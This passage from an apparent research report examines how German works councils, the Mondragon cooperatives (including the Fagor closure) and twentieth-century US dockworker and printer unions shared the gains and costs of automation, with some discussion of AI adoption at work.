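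Layoffs at rival plants without robots are harder to see. The matched comparison can use the rivals' workers as the benchmark, so their losses make workers at the automated plant look more secure. If councils do lead to more productive robots, the rivals of plants with councils would lose more business, which would exaggerate the councils' benefit. Studies of whole regions partly avoid this problem because they include everyone. Findeisen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dauth and others, which found that robots reduced employment mainly in German regions with few union members.

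Workers in small plants seldom have a council. In 2015, councils covered 9 percent of workers in plants with 5 to 50 employees, compared with 89 percent in plants with more than 500.

### From robots to AI

A council may have more power over AI than over a fenced-off robot, because employers often need its consent for software that could monitor staff. But councils negotiate with employers, and employees often start using AI on their own. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that more than half of German employees use AI at work, mostly through applications their employer didn't introduce. A council has little to negotiate when employees quietly use a chatbot to write reports, even if the firm later finds that it needs fewer people to write them.

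Early evidence on jobs is mildly reassuring. *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (2026) uses a survey of works council members by WSI, a research institute with close links to German unions. Other digital technologies had often increased people's workload, but many council members said that AI had reduced it. Over two years, the workplaces that introduced AI gained slightly more jobs than they lost. Because every workplace surveyed has a council, the survey can't show what the councils changed. A lighter workload could also come shortly before job cuts.

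Works councils may affect whether AI gets used at all. A study by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin found that employees' willingness to accept AI often depends on the council's involvement, according to heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) examines how councils at three German technology companies tried to influence AI tools, which can show how a council gains influence but not how many jobs it saves.

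Research has yet to compare similar firms with and without worker representatives that adopt the same kind of AI. An Oxford Internet Institute project running from November 2025 to September 2028 is combining company records with new employer surveys to find out whether worker representation affects which AI systems firms adopt and how they use them.

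## Mondragon: how a large cooperative group chooses technology and handles lost jobs

Mondragon is a group of worker cooperatives in the Basque Country of northern Spain. It began in the 1950s, when five former students of a local technical school started making stoves. It now has about 71,400 workers in manufacturing, retail, banking and education. While a German works council can resist dismissals at its own plant, a Mondragon member can vote on the cooperative's investment plans and, if the work there runs out, can often transfer to another cooperative in the group.

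### How the group works

Each cooperative is a separate business. Its members meet once a year in a general assembly, where each has one vote, to decide on major investments and new lines of business. They elect a governing council, which appoints the top managers who run the firm from day to day. Most cooperatives also have a social council, which the workforce elects to take concerns about safety and working conditions to management and to explain management's decisions to workers. The social council can ask an engineer or supervisor to solve a problem, but it can't overrule them.

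Each member's stake and share of retained profit stay in an individual capital account until the member leaves. The cooperative can repay this money only if it is still solvent.

Each cooperative also puts at least 13 percent of its profit into a fund for its division, a set of cooperatives in related industries, according to Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025*. This money evens out profits among those cooperatives or covers part of a member's losses.

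When a cooperative has too little work, LagunAro, the group's mutual insurance fund, prefers to move members to another cooperative, according to *Inter-Cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon* (Arando and Arenaza Bengoa, 2018). It can also pay members 80 percent of their normal pay for hours lost in a slump, or unemployment benefit at the same rate for up to two years. It can fund early retirement for members in their late fifties, or give a lump sum to someone who leaves.

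Transfers could change which machines are worth buying. In an earlier example, a cooperative turned down a worthwhile system because it had too little useful work for the 40 displaced members, although a growing firm nearby could have used them. If that firm belonged to the same group, the 40 could move there as members and the cooperative could buy the system. This works only while another cooperative has suitable vacancies.

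### Members approve the plan and engineers choose the machines

Frey and colleagues interviewed eight people to find out how members influence technology in practice. Four worked at group bodies such as the headquarters and a research center, three at a car-parts maker with about 4,000 workers worldwide, and one at a software firm with about 80.

Every four years, managers and research staff at each cooperative draft an innovation plan. The governing council can send the draft back for changes before the general assembly votes on it. At the car-parts maker, members approved making parts for electric cars and building a new factory. At the software firm, they approved opening a new overseas office and switching to open-source development, in which programmers build on code that anyone may use and change.

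The head of research at the car-parts maker said that disagreement at the final vote is very unlikely, because by then managers have discussed the draft with both councils at monthly meetings. This could mean managers deal with objections early, or that the vote is largely a formality.

Members don't vote on particular machines. When the car-parts maker needed a new way to melt aluminum, senior engineers chose one without discussing it with shop-floor workers. Managers also time how long the worker-owners take on each task, and use these time studies to set the pace of work on new machines. Even so, the firm may well monitor its workers less than conventional firms do, as Bowles and Gintis expected of cooperatives.

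Workers have more influence over how a machine is installed. The car-parts maker needed industrial washing machines for a BMW contract, and its engineers set up a project team that included shop-floor workers. The team discussed where to put the machines, how to make them comfortable to use and how much of the work to automate. It quickly chose more automation because that would make production run more smoothly. The workers had little reason to object, since as members they would keep their jobs.

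Workers objected more strongly to a project that made their work unpleasant. The car-parts maker had begun recycling aluminum to save money and reduce its environmental impact, but the process gave off vapors that made conditions very uncomfortable. Workers complained to the social council, which called for the project to stop. The council had no power to enforce this, but the engineers developed a way to clean the recycled metal before melting it, and the project continued.

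Frey and colleagues think managers take such complaints seriously because they depend on a governing council that the workers elect. But the complaint about the vapors was the only clear case of discontent they found, and it ended well. Only one of the eight interviewees came from the shop floor, so the study could easily have missed disputes that workers lost. Urko Lopez, one of the three authors, works at Mondragon University's business faculty, whose dean was one of the interviewees. Frey and colleagues state that the university had no influence on the research.

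### Why change tends to be gradual

At the software firm, some long-serving developers didn't want to use the open-source methods that the assembly had approved. Managers couldn't threaten to dismiss them, so they set up teams of willing developers to try the new methods and gave the others projects that suited their existing skills. "Why would you push somebody toward the technology if he really doesn't want to?" the innovation manager asked. He said this approach depended on the firm having enough projects to keep both groups busy.

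Frey and colleagues conclude that the two cooperatives favor incremental innovation, improving products and processes in steps that the existing workforce can manage. A member can lose their job only for serious misconduct, or if the cooperative fails and no other cooperative takes them on. Because managers can't simply replace people, they have to find technology that suits the current members or persuade them to retrain. The car-parts maker also benefited from keeping its workers. It staffed part of its new factory with people from older plants, whose experience of casting metal helped it design a more flexible production line.

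The study has no conventional firm for comparison, so it can't show that ownership caused this preference. Car-parts makers and industrial software firms may change gradually no matter who owns them, because their customers change gradually. Frey and colleagues note that German industries with strong worker representation follow a similar path. German workers seldom own their firms, so secure jobs may matter more here than ownership.

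A sudden change would be a much harder test of this approach. The software firm could leave its reluctant developers alone because clients were still paying for their kind of work. If AI let rivals do that work for a fraction of the price, the members would have to retrain those developers, transfer them or share a lower income.

### What happened to the members of Fagor

Fagor Electrodomésticos, which made household appliances, was Mondragon's first cooperative and its largest industrial one. In 2005 it bought Brandt, a French competitor, for €162 million. Because it couldn't raise enough capital from its members, it borrowed, and its debts reached 81 percent of its assets. The housing crash of 2008 then sharply reduced demand for new kitchen appliances. Fagor's sales fell by a third between 2007 and 2012, and by the end its debts were 97 percent of its assets.

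Fagor was also slow to adapt. As early as 1988, an internal report had identified a technology gap between Fagor and its best competitors. In the crisis, rivals quickly moved production of their cheaper products to low-cost countries, but Fagor kept 65 to 70 percent of its production in high-cost countries. In October 2013, Fagor asked the group for another €170 million. The group refused, according to NCEO's *Mondragon's Fagor Cooperative Declares Bankruptcy*, and Fagor closed.

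Fagor's closure is a better test of job security than a recession because the jobs were gone for good, as they would be after automation, though automation didn't cause the closure.

Many members had moved or retired before the end. In 2008, for example, Fagor cut 150 jobs through early retirement and transfers, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large restructurings. Arando and Arenaza Bengoa report that the workforce at its plants in Mondragon fell from 3,479 in 2005 to 1,628 in 2012. LagunAro's help was decisive in this reduction. Members' job security therefore gave them a good chance of another job, or of an income until they could draw a pension, but didn't protect the jobs they already had.

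When Fagor closed, 1,895 members lost their jobs. The group set up an employment office, which recorded each person's skills and looked for vacancies elsewhere. It counted a member as having a "solution" once they had another job or had retired early.

| Situation of the 1,895 members | Dec 2013 | Dec 2014 | Dec 2015 | Dec 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to another cooperative | 671 | 1,062 | 1,084 | 1,012 |
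| Retired early | – | 336 | 480 | 526 |
| Worked for the firm that bought Fagor's plants | – | 112 | 167 | 212 |
| Had no solution yet | 1,224 | 385 | 164 | 145 |

By this measure, the group had found solutions for 92 percent of the members after three years. That is an impressive result in a country with very high unemployment, but only about 65 percent had jobs, some of them temporary. Another 28 percent had retired early. The count has no separate line for members who took a lump sum.

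The early retirees had to be at least 55. They received 80 percent of their former pay until they were 60, then a reduced pension. A few months after they retired, the cooperatives needed more people and the group offered them work again, but only one accepted. Retraining was less popular at first. The group presented a three-year vocational course to 340 people who were hard to place, and 52 enrolled in the first year.

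Some workers tried to save their plant instead. In November 2013, employees staged a lock-in at Fagor's Edesa factory, and one told Fortune (2013) that parts of the business could reopen and be viable. CNA-CATA, an appliance maker from outside the group, later restarted some of Fagor's production. LagunAro gave the former members hired by CNA-CATA until December 2017 to return to the cooperative system.

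### Workers without that protection

These figures cover only members. When Fagor closed, it also had 108 temporary employees who weren't members, and Arando and Arenaza Bengoa don't follow what happened to them. The number of non-members may have been higher, since Eurofound counted 2,093 affected workers in Spain, of whom 1,603 were members.

Fagor had about 5,600 employees, most of them abroad, and its French and Polish subsidiaries also filed for bankruptcy. NCEO reported that Mondragon had promised to help all 5,600. But *Fagor Electrodomésticos, in creditors’ pre-contest*, an announcement in Mondragon's magazine TU Lankide, promised support only for the cooperative's members.

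Temporary workers at other cooperatives may also have lost their jobs because of the transfers. LagunAro's rules give unemployed members priority over temporary staff when a cooperative fills a vacancy. The employment office asked cooperatives to tell it when fixed-term contracts were due to end, so that people from Fagor could take those jobs. Group officials said this was traumatic in very few cases, but Arando and Arenaza Bengoa interviewed only the group's own human resources staff. Any count of Fagor's job losses would also leave out temporary workers whose contracts ended at other cooperatives.

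### Who paid

Members who kept an income still lost savings, because the money in their capital accounts had financed Fagor and was lost when the firm failed. Small investors outside the cooperative also lost money. Arando and Arenaza Bengoa give no total for either group. Economists had warned that cooperative members risk their jobs and savings in the same firm, and members at Fagor lost both.

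Other cooperatives had already spent heavily to keep Fagor open. The group's central funds provided €174 million in loans, €82 million in capital and €44 million in guarantees. A smaller cluster of neighboring cooperatives, also called Fagor, gave another €31 million between 2008 and 2013, and their members took pay cuts of around 10 percent. An executive at one of them estimated that each member had contributed between €15,000 and €26,000.

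Members of the insurance fund, Lagun-Aro, paid again after the closure. TU Lankide's *Lagun-Aro EPSV’S General Assembly agrees to improve early retirement benefits* (2013) reports that they voted for better early retirement terms and more money for employment aid, which meant higher contributions, according to CECOP, a European federation of cooperatives. Taxpayers paid comparatively little because Lagun-Aro covered the unemployment benefits.

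The aid may have made Fagor's failure worse. Arando and Arenaza Bengoa mainly blame the market, but accept that the large sums may have kept the firm's members from seeing the danger. A research group at UPV/EHU, the public university of the Basque Country, found that personnel practices had also worsened the firm's problems and hindered its rescue. These included hiring members' children, tolerating more absence from work and letting subordinates dominate their managers. Mondragon has since adopted a policy of "responsible solidarity," which lets it attach conditions to its help and limits that help to temporary difficulties.

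If AI permanently replaced a cooperative's work, a policy of helping only with temporary difficulties would offer it little, but its members could still turn to LagunAro, the insurance fund. LagunAro spent €21.9 million on employment aid in 2025 and had €177.6 million in reserve, enough for eight years at that rate. If ten times as many members needed help, the reserve would last about ten months.

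Mondragon had about 80,000 workers in 2013, so Fagor's members were less than 3 percent of the total, and other cooperatives were hiring again within months. The group couldn't order those cooperatives to take Fagor's members and relied on their goodwill. If AI took over the same office work in every cooperative at once, the group would probably run out of vacancies before it ran out of money, because no cooperative would have places for the others' clerks.

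### Owners at home and employees abroad

Mondragon's industrial cooperatives employed an average of 26,975 people in 2025, of whom 9,708 worked at plants outside Spain. Almost none of those foreign workers are members. A cooperative usually owns its foreign subsidiary as an ordinary company, and the cooperative's managers and the president of its governing council sit on the subsidiary's board. Anjel Errasti, an economist at UPV/EHU, calls these businesses "coopitalist," because they are cooperatives at home and capitalist firms abroad.

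Majetić, Errasti and Heiss (2025), in *Internationalization of the Social and Solidarity Economy*, asked 14 current and former Mondragon managers why they hadn't extended membership to foreign workers. One answered that the aim of expanding was "the benefit and profit of our people back in the Basque Country." Others said that foreign workers lacked initiative, or would leave for slightly better pay. Some feared that a subsidiary owned by its workers might break away from the group.

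Majetić and colleagues reject the claim that these workers are unsuited to cooperation, pointing out that waste recyclers in Brazil and farmers in Mexico and China have organized themselves collectively. They openly criticize Mondragon, and they interviewed no one from the subsidiaries' shop floors, so their study shows how managers justify the policy but not what the employees want.

Mondragon's defenders point out that some countries' laws make it hard to set up a cooperative. They also note that cooperatives that expanded abroad created more jobs and took on more members in the Basque Country than those that stayed at home. That suggests they weren't just moving work to cheaper places, though stronger cooperatives may have been more likely to expand. Even if foreign plants do protect Basque jobs, defenders who make this argument accept that members benefit most.

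Another reply, which some researchers support, is that the subsidiaries treat their employees more cooperatively than other multinationals do. But when Errasti compared eleven Mondragon plants near Shanghai with conventional multinationals in the same area, he found no significant differences in wages, hours or training.

Extending membership has worked better in Spain. In 2008, Fagor Ederlan, a car-parts cooperative, let the nearly 900 workers at its subsidiary in neighboring Navarre buy part of the business. By 2023, the subsidiary had become an independent cooperative. That took 15 years, in a region with similar laws and a familiar culture.

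Eroski, the group's supermarket chain, has made less progress. In 2006 its governing body proposed admitting workers from its Spanish subsidiaries as members, but it abandoned the plan when the financial crisis brought the company close to collapse. In 2025 only 8,336 of its 28,200 workers were members. Supermarkets are the most familiar setting for so-so automation such as self-checkout, and the seven in ten Eroski workers who are not members would have no vote on it.

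Most of the evidence about Mondragon's job security leaves out a large part of its workforce, the workers who are not members. If a cooperative replaced 40 people at a plant in Mexico with robots, those workers would have no vote and no right to a transfer, while members in the Basque Country would share the savings. Researchers have yet to compare how often Mondragon automates members' and non-members' jobs.

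### When successful cooperatives leave

The managers who worried that foreign subsidiaries might break away had seen Basque cooperatives leave the group. Two of its most successful businesses, Orona and ULMA, left in 2022. Orona, which makes elevators, had 5,500 workers, fewer than a third of whom were members. ULMA, a set of nine cooperatives in construction, packaging and other industries, had 5,200 workers, just over half of whom were members.

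Each cooperative is free to leave, which limits how much the others can ask of it. Sharing profits is a form of insurance that costs a successful cooperative money every year and helps it only if it gets into trouble. The cooperatives least likely to need this insurance have the most reason to leave, and when they do, the rest have a smaller fund and fewer places to send workers who lose their jobs. Orona's departure was a particular loss because it was one of the main cooperatives that Fagor had expected to take its workers in 2013.

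AI could increase this pressure. Suppose it doubled one cooperative's profits and left another with too little work. The second would need money and job transfers for its workers just when the first had the most to gain by leaving the group. Arrangements that cope well with ordinary bad luck might not survive if AI created lasting winners and losers among the cooperatives.

### Jobs, investment and AI since 2025

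The group as a whole is still growing. In 2025 it created 1,346 jobs, and its sales rose 1 percent to €11.3 billion. *Mondragon Taldeak 1.346 enplegu berri sortu zituen iaz* (2026), an article in the Basque-language newspaper Berria, describes this as a reversal of the 2024 trend. Only 277 of the new jobs were in industry, according to TU Lankide's *MONDRAGON achieved a turnover of €11,322 million and created 1,346 new jobs*. Even so, industrial employment rose while industrial sales fell slightly. Total sales grew another 2.5 percent in the first four months of 2026.

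The cooperatives also increased their industrial investment by 9.7 percent in 2025, to €220 million. This makes it hard to argue that fear of risk or approaching retirement has stopped members from investing, although the total doesn't show how much they spent on automation.

Mondragon funds joint projects on AI, chatbots and robotics. In 2025, its research center, Ikerlan, and its bank, Laboral Kutxa, founded Innkia, a company that develops AI tools for businesses. At the group's annual congress in July 2026, representatives of all the cooperatives revised the fund that pays for new ventures. Mondragon aims to launch three more businesses by the end of the year, according to TU Lankide's *MONDRAGON reaffirms its strategy to drive the businesses of the future*.

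New businesses could eventually provide work for members whose jobs disappear, but they are still small. The group has recently started or bought 24 businesses, which together employ 350 people. That is fewer than the 410 members in long-term unemployment at the end of 2025, and less than a fifth of the number who lost their jobs when Fagor closed. The annual report doesn't estimate how many existing jobs AI might replace.

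Mondragon also sells automation to other firms. Its three industrial automation cooperatives had sales of €382 million in 2025, including production lines worth more than €80 million for ElringKlinger, a German car-parts company. DanobatGroup, which makes machine tools and has launched a range of precision robots, sold another €366 million. Together they account for about 15 percent of the group's industrial sales.

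Members of these cooperatives earn income from automation elsewhere. When a customer replaces workers with a Mondragon production line, some of the savings go to the people who built it, and the customer's workers have no say. Mondragon pools profits within divisions, so if its own car-parts makers lost work to automation, little of this income would reach them that way, although the central funds could pass some of it on.

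## How dockworkers and printers bargained over automation in the twentieth century

Members of a cooperative share in what a machine saves because they own the firm. Workers who don't own the firm can sometimes bargain for a share by giving up union work rules that keep the employer from making full use of the machine. Dockworkers on the US West Coast made this kind of agreement in 1960, and New York's newspaper printers did so in 1974.

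### The work rules the dockworkers sold

In the 1950s, longshoremen still stowed most cargo by hand, working in the ship's hold while a winch lifted goods in and out in bundles called sling loads. Since the 1930s, their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won considerable control over this work. Sling loads of many goods were limited to 2,100 pounds. Eight men usually worked each hold, and Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, describes how four would drink coffee and play cards while the other four worked. Cargo that arrived at the pier on one pallet had to be moved to another before it went aboard.

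These rules created jobs and gave men a rest from exhausting work, but they made each ship more expensive to load. The union had long resisted new machines. By 1957, its investigators thought it could accept them in return for protection, and its leaders doubted they could resist the machines forever.

In October 1960 the union and the employers signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. Under its terms, set out in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could change methods of work, use labor-saving machines and hire only as many men as an operation needed. The number of men in the hold could fall to four where machines moved the cargo, but had to be six for unloading by hand and eight for loading by hand. The agreement ended the double handling of pallets and kept the weight limit only for loads that longshoremen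 built in the old way with the old number of men.

If the two sides couldn't agree on how many men a new method required, the employers could use their own number while the dispute went through the grievance process. The union could still object to an excessive workload, but the agreement's definition of "speed-up" excluded extra output from machines or from the removal of work rules.

In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million from an interim deal in 1959, the fund came to $29 million. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), the fund was to top up the earnings of men who lost hours to mechanization, pay for early retirement or a lump sum at the normal retirement age, and improve death and disability benefits. The agreement also banned layoffs caused by automation.

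A man who retired at 65 after 25 years received a lump sum of $7,920, about a year and a half of basic pay at 35 hours a week. He could instead retire at 62 and take the money in monthly installments of $220 until his regular pension began.

The income guarantee covered hours lost to new methods, but not hours lost because trade was poor. If the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. If a local branch stopped work in violation of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, so men who struck against the new methods would reduce their own benefits.

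### How much of the saving reached the workers

Divided evenly among roughly 10,000 fully registered longshoremen, the fund was worth about $500 a year each, or five weeks' basic pay. Carlsson estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, which would mean the fund gave workers about a seventh of the saving. But Carlsson cites no source for the $200 million, so that share is only a rough guide.

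Workers don't seem to have received a further share of the gains through wages. Basic pay rose by 24 percent in the five years before the agreement, from $2.27 to $2.82 an hour, and by 20 percent in the five years after it, to $3.38. Consumer prices rose more slowly in the second period, so real wages grew at about the same rate in both.

Few men needed the income guarantee in these years. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and in 1966 the fund still held $13 million. The union voted to divide the money among the fully registered men, at $1,200 each. The first agreement therefore shows that in a boom a union can sell its work rules without its members losing their jobs, but not whether the guarantee would have held in an industry that was losing work.

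The effect on the work is disputed. Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director, took part in the negotiations and later wrote that longshoremen had accepted the new technology partly "because it made the work easier," as quoted by Air Freight News. Weir (1967), a fierce critic of the union's leaders, reported in *B Men and Automation* that the accident rate rose by 20 percent on the West Coast in the agreement's first year and fell slightly on the East Coast. One year of figures is too little to settle the dispute, and both accounts could be right, because the heaviest work in the hold fell largely to men who had no part in the deal.

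### The men who weren't fully registered

The fund covered only men who were fully registered in 1960, known as A men. B men ranked below them. They worked on the docks permanently and paid union dues but had no vote, and they chose their jobs after the A men had taken the best ones. Casual workers, whom employers hired by the day, took what was left.

Employers based their payments on the cargo that all these men handled. Weir estimates that the men eligible for the retirement bonus moved little more than half of it. B men, casuals and anyone who became an A man after 1960 moved the rest and received nothing from the fund. Weir also reports that in 1963 the union's president, Harry Bridges, worked with the employers to expel 82 B men from the docks after secret trials on undisclosed charges. More than 80 percent of them were Black.

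Even some A men became dissatisfied. The A men approved the 1960 agreement by two to one but its 1966 renewal by only seven to five, according to the socialist group Workers' Liberty. Weir writes that the renewal lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle and won in San Francisco, where retired men could vote. These retirees had already collected their bonuses but helped to decide the terms for those still working.

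The division resembles the one between members and hired workers in a cooperative. The incentive to exclude people is also similar, because each additional claimant on a fixed fund reduces the others' shares.

### Containers and the strike of 1971

The shipping container, which transformed the docks, is a standard metal box that a crane can move between a ship and a truck or train without anyone touching the goods inside. In 1960, shipping lines used containers only on a few domestic routes, and the West Coast negotiators didn't discuss them, according to Bridgman (2021) in *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*. The negotiators agreed on a fixed price for an open-ended right to mechanize, with smaller gangs and heavier sling loads in mind.

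The 1966 renewal made the terms worse for the workers. It raised the retirement bonus to about $13,000, but the union gave up the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week just before its members were most likely to need it. Containers spread rapidly over the next few years, and their share of the Pacific ports' general cargo more than doubled between 1969 and 1973.

Containers also allowed work to leave the docks. Longshoremen had always packed cargo into the ship, but warehouse workers from a rival union, the Teamsters, could pack a container miles inland. On July 1, 1971, about 15,000 longshoremen went on strike over this and the loss of hours. It closed the Pacific ports for 134 days in total, with a break of about three months that began when a court ordered the men back to work. The Bureau's later report, *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*, calls it the longest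 longshore strike in the country's history.

The settlement restored a pay guarantee of 36 hours a week for A men and 18 for B men, who had received none in 1960. But employers limited their liability to $5.2 million a year. An A man without any work would have collected about $8,800 a year at the basic rate, so that limit could have supported about 590 such men, or 4 percent of the workforce. The guarantee was good protection against a moderate loss of hours, but the fund was too small to protect most of the men if work collapsed.

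The union did less well on control of container work. Employers agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed within 50 miles of a port. In May 1972 a federal judge ruled the tax illegal, and a month later another ruling went against an older clause that had reserved some of the packing for longshoremen. The union also failed to stop employers from keeping "steady men," skilled workers who ran the new cranes for one company instead of taking turns through the union's hiring hall, though an arbitrator limited how many days they could work. Travis Johnston concludes in the Journal of Labor and Society that the strike did little to settle who controlled the pace of mechanization.

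The number of workers under the contract fell from about 18,000 in 1958 to 13,000 in 1973. A new contract that year barred cuts to the registered workforce, other than through normal departures, unless both sides agreed. Basic pay more than doubled between 1960 and 1974, to $6.10 an hour, and rose faster than prices. The union has kept its position since then. By 2028, pensions for its longest-serving members will reach $113,000 a year, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*.

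### Who gained from the container

Bridgman used employers' records from the Pacific ports and the Port of New York and New Jersey to track labor costs as containers spread. The hours needed to move a ton of cargo fell sharply, and so did wages per ton. But employers paid so much more into pensions, income guarantees and other benefits that the total labor cost per ton hardly fell between 1967 and 1972. On the Pacific Coast it rose at first. Labor costs did not fall much until about a decade after containers arrived, when these payments shrank or ended.

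Suppose a cargo took 100 hours of labor to unload at $5 an hour, and containers cut this to 20 hours. Wages would fall from $500 to $100. If employers had to pay the $400 saved into pensions and guarantees, their labor costs would stay the same, and dockworkers and retirees would receive all of the labor savings. The shipping lines would still gain, because a ship that had spent days in port could leave within hours.

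Customers did not benefit from containers right away. Bridgman found no fall in US import freight rates that he could attribute to containers during those first years, which he blames on strong unions and weak competition among ports. His freight data cover imports by air and land as well as by sea, so they could hide a modest fall at the docks, but the labor cost figures come directly from the employers.

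This is much larger than the seventh that workers may have received from the 1960 fund, which suggests that the first agreement was a poor guide to their bargaining power. They got most of their share later, by negotiating again once the container's value was clear.

Dockworkers in New York reached a similar result, but their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, resisted mechanization until a strike in 1964. The union then accepted smaller work gangs in stages, in exchange for at least 1,600 hours' pay a year for men who regularly reported for work. A charge on cargo financed the guarantee. Marc Levinson, a historian of the shipping container, notes that a container tax was still supporting displaced New York longshoremen in 2005.

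Dock employment in New York fell much further. Freeman (2000), in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, reports that more than 35,000 men registered for dock work in 1954, and that by 1989 some 8,000 longshoremen moved 50 percent more goods, or more than six times as much per person. The gain per hour was probably smaller, since many men in the 1950s worked only occasionally and a government commission had begun removing them from the register before containers arrived.

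Carlsson argues that the 1960 agreement killed the port of San Francisco. This is doubtful because Manhattan's docks also emptied, even though their union had resisted. Both cities lacked the open land and rail links that containers need and that Oakland and New Jersey had.

### The printers' guarantee of a job for life

New York's newspaper printers began with even more control than the dockworkers. They set type on Linotypes, keyboard machines that cast each line in hot metal. Their foremen belonged to the same union they did, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union. A printer with a steady job could hire his own substitute for the day. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* describes a work rule under which printers set "bogus," type that the newspaper paid for and then threw away.

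Freeman writes that the union had a virtual veto over automation. In December 1962 the union went on strike over pay and over punched paper tape, which could run a Linotype without anyone at the keyboard. The city's main newspapers stopped printing for 114 days. The settlement strictly limited the use of tape, banned layoffs caused by it, and gave the printers part of the savings.

The veto could leave both sides without any savings. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the savings in wages. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, said the paper was too short of money to pay and got rid of the computer. The printers kept their work but had no savings to share, a result close to Grout's hold-up problem.

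By the early 1970s, newspapers elsewhere were setting type photographically with computers. In September 1973 the local's president, Bertram Powers, went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice to look at the equipment. According to History of Information, a salesman told him that it could make union printers irrelevant. The following May, the Daily News showed this by printing two million papers a day without union printers.

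The printers signed a new eleven-year contract with the Daily News and The New York Times that summer. It guaranteed a job for life to 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes. In return, management could automate without limit, scrap old work rules and ignore seniority in assigning and retraining people. Printers who agreed to retire received $2,500, and everyone else got one six-month paid leave. Union members approved the contract by 1,009 to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*.

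The publishers paid so much to workers they had just shown they could do without probably in part because they needed the union's consent to make the change permanent. In bargaining after the long strike, the newspapers had given up their right to introduce new forms of automation. A lifetime guarantee also costs less each year as people leave. If 5 percent of the 1,785 had left annually, about 1,015 would have remained when the contract ended.

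The Times set its last issue by Linotype on July 2, 1978, four years after the agreement. Freeman writes that the composing rooms soon became "ghost towns." The guarantee protected the people who held the jobs, and nobody replaced them when they left. The International Typographical Union, one of the oldest in the country, survived only by merging with the much larger Communications Workers of America.

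Other newspaper workers also lost bargaining power, because automation let managers publish even if most of the staff went on strike. Two decades later, the Daily News and the Post used this advantage in fierce attacks on their remaining unions.

### Why the dockworkers kept their bargaining power

| | West Coast docks, 1960 | New York docks, 1964 | New York newspapers, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the union gave up | Gang sizes, most load limits, double handling | Gang sizes, in stages | Control over typesetting technology |
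| What workers received | A $29 million fund and a ban on layoffs | At least 1,600 hours' pay a year | A job for life |
| Who qualified | Fully registered men | Men who regularly reported for work | 1,785 employees and substitutes |
| Afterwards | 18,000 workers in 1958, 13,000 in 1973 | Over 35,000 workers in 1954, about 8,000 in 1989 | The craft disappeared |

All three bargains protected the people who already had the jobs. Freeman calls it "a magnificent accomplishment" that a generation of printers and longshoremen lived out their lives securely while their occupations nearly disappeared. But only the dockworkers could keep bargaining for themselves and for later dockworkers.

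Dockworkers kept more bargaining power than printers mainly because ships still had to unload at a port. The West Coast union negotiated for the whole coast, so when cargo moved from San Francisco to Oakland, it stayed under the same contract. Fewer dockworkers handled each ship, but they could still stop it, and a stopped container ship cost its owners more than a stopped older ship. Newspaper text could be entered from any keyboard, so once reporters typed their stories straight into a computer, printers were no longer needed to retype them.

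The dockworkers' losses fit this explanation. They kept the work at the ship's side but lost much of the container packing, which could go to inland warehouses.

The length of the contracts also mattered. The West Coast agreement expired after less than six years, so the union could ask for pensions and guarantees again in later negotiations, as the container's effects became clear. The printers sold an unlimited right to automate in a single deal. But a shorter contract might not have gained them much, because they would have had less to withhold at each new negotiation.

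The printers probably got close to the best deal available. They agreed to automation at almost the last moment when their consent had any value to employers, and their lifetime jobs gave them more security than the dockworkers got from a bonus and a capped guarantee of 36 hours' pay. A group that expects technology to make its work unnecessary may do well to accept a guarantee for its current members, even if that means the end of its union.

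### Scandinavian data agreements and British technology agreements

The American unions bargained over what workers would receive for accepting machines that employers had chosen, while Scandinavian unions tried to influence the choice. Norway's metalworkers began studying computer systems with researchers from the Norwegian Computing Center in the early 1970s, and in 1975 the national union and employer federations signed a general agreement on computers at work. Employers had to inform workers about new systems early and in plain language, and workers could elect a "data steward" to represent them. Managers still made the final decision, so the data steward lacked the veto that the New York printers had.

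Printers took part in the most ambitious attempt to change the technology itself. In the early 1980s, the Nordic graphic workers' unions joined Swedish and Danish researchers in the UTOPIA project. They designed newspaper page-layout software to use printers' skills instead of replacing them, and tried it at Aftonbladet, a Stockholm newspaper. The project showed that workers could help design a good tool, but the software never became a commercial success. Newspapers could buy other systems that did not require a skilled printer.

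In Britain, the Trades Union Congress urged its member unions in 1979 to sign "new technology agreements" before machines arrived. Many of the resulting agreements covered office staff. The agreements dealt mostly with job security, pay, training and the health effects of computer screens, and seldom gave unions a part in designing or choosing the equipment. They depended on employers being willing to bargain. In 1986, Rupert Murdoch's News International moved its London newspapers to a new computerized plant at Wapping and dismissed the production workers who went on strike.

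The evidence from both regions is thin, but it suggests that these agreements changed the terms on which employers introduced technology more than the technology itself. If workers wanted a different machine, a right to early information did not ensure that a supplier would build it or that an employer would buy it.

### How unusual these bargains were

Few union contracts have contained anything like a $29 million fund or a job for life. *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020) reviews US contracts from the 1940s onwards. Some early ones let unions block new technology, but the most common right over its introduction is advance notice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1971) lists arrangements between these extremes, such as gradual job reductions on the railroads, transfers between Ford plants and an automation fund at the meatpacker Armour.

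Historians write about the dockworkers and printers partly because they did so well, so the two cases are not a representative sample. Both unions could shut down businesses that lost money every day they were idle. New York's elevator operators could once bring the city to a halt too, but passengers learned to press the buttons themselves. The number of operators fell by 55 percent between 1950 and 1970. Their union won some severance pay, pensions and retraining but could not slow the change.

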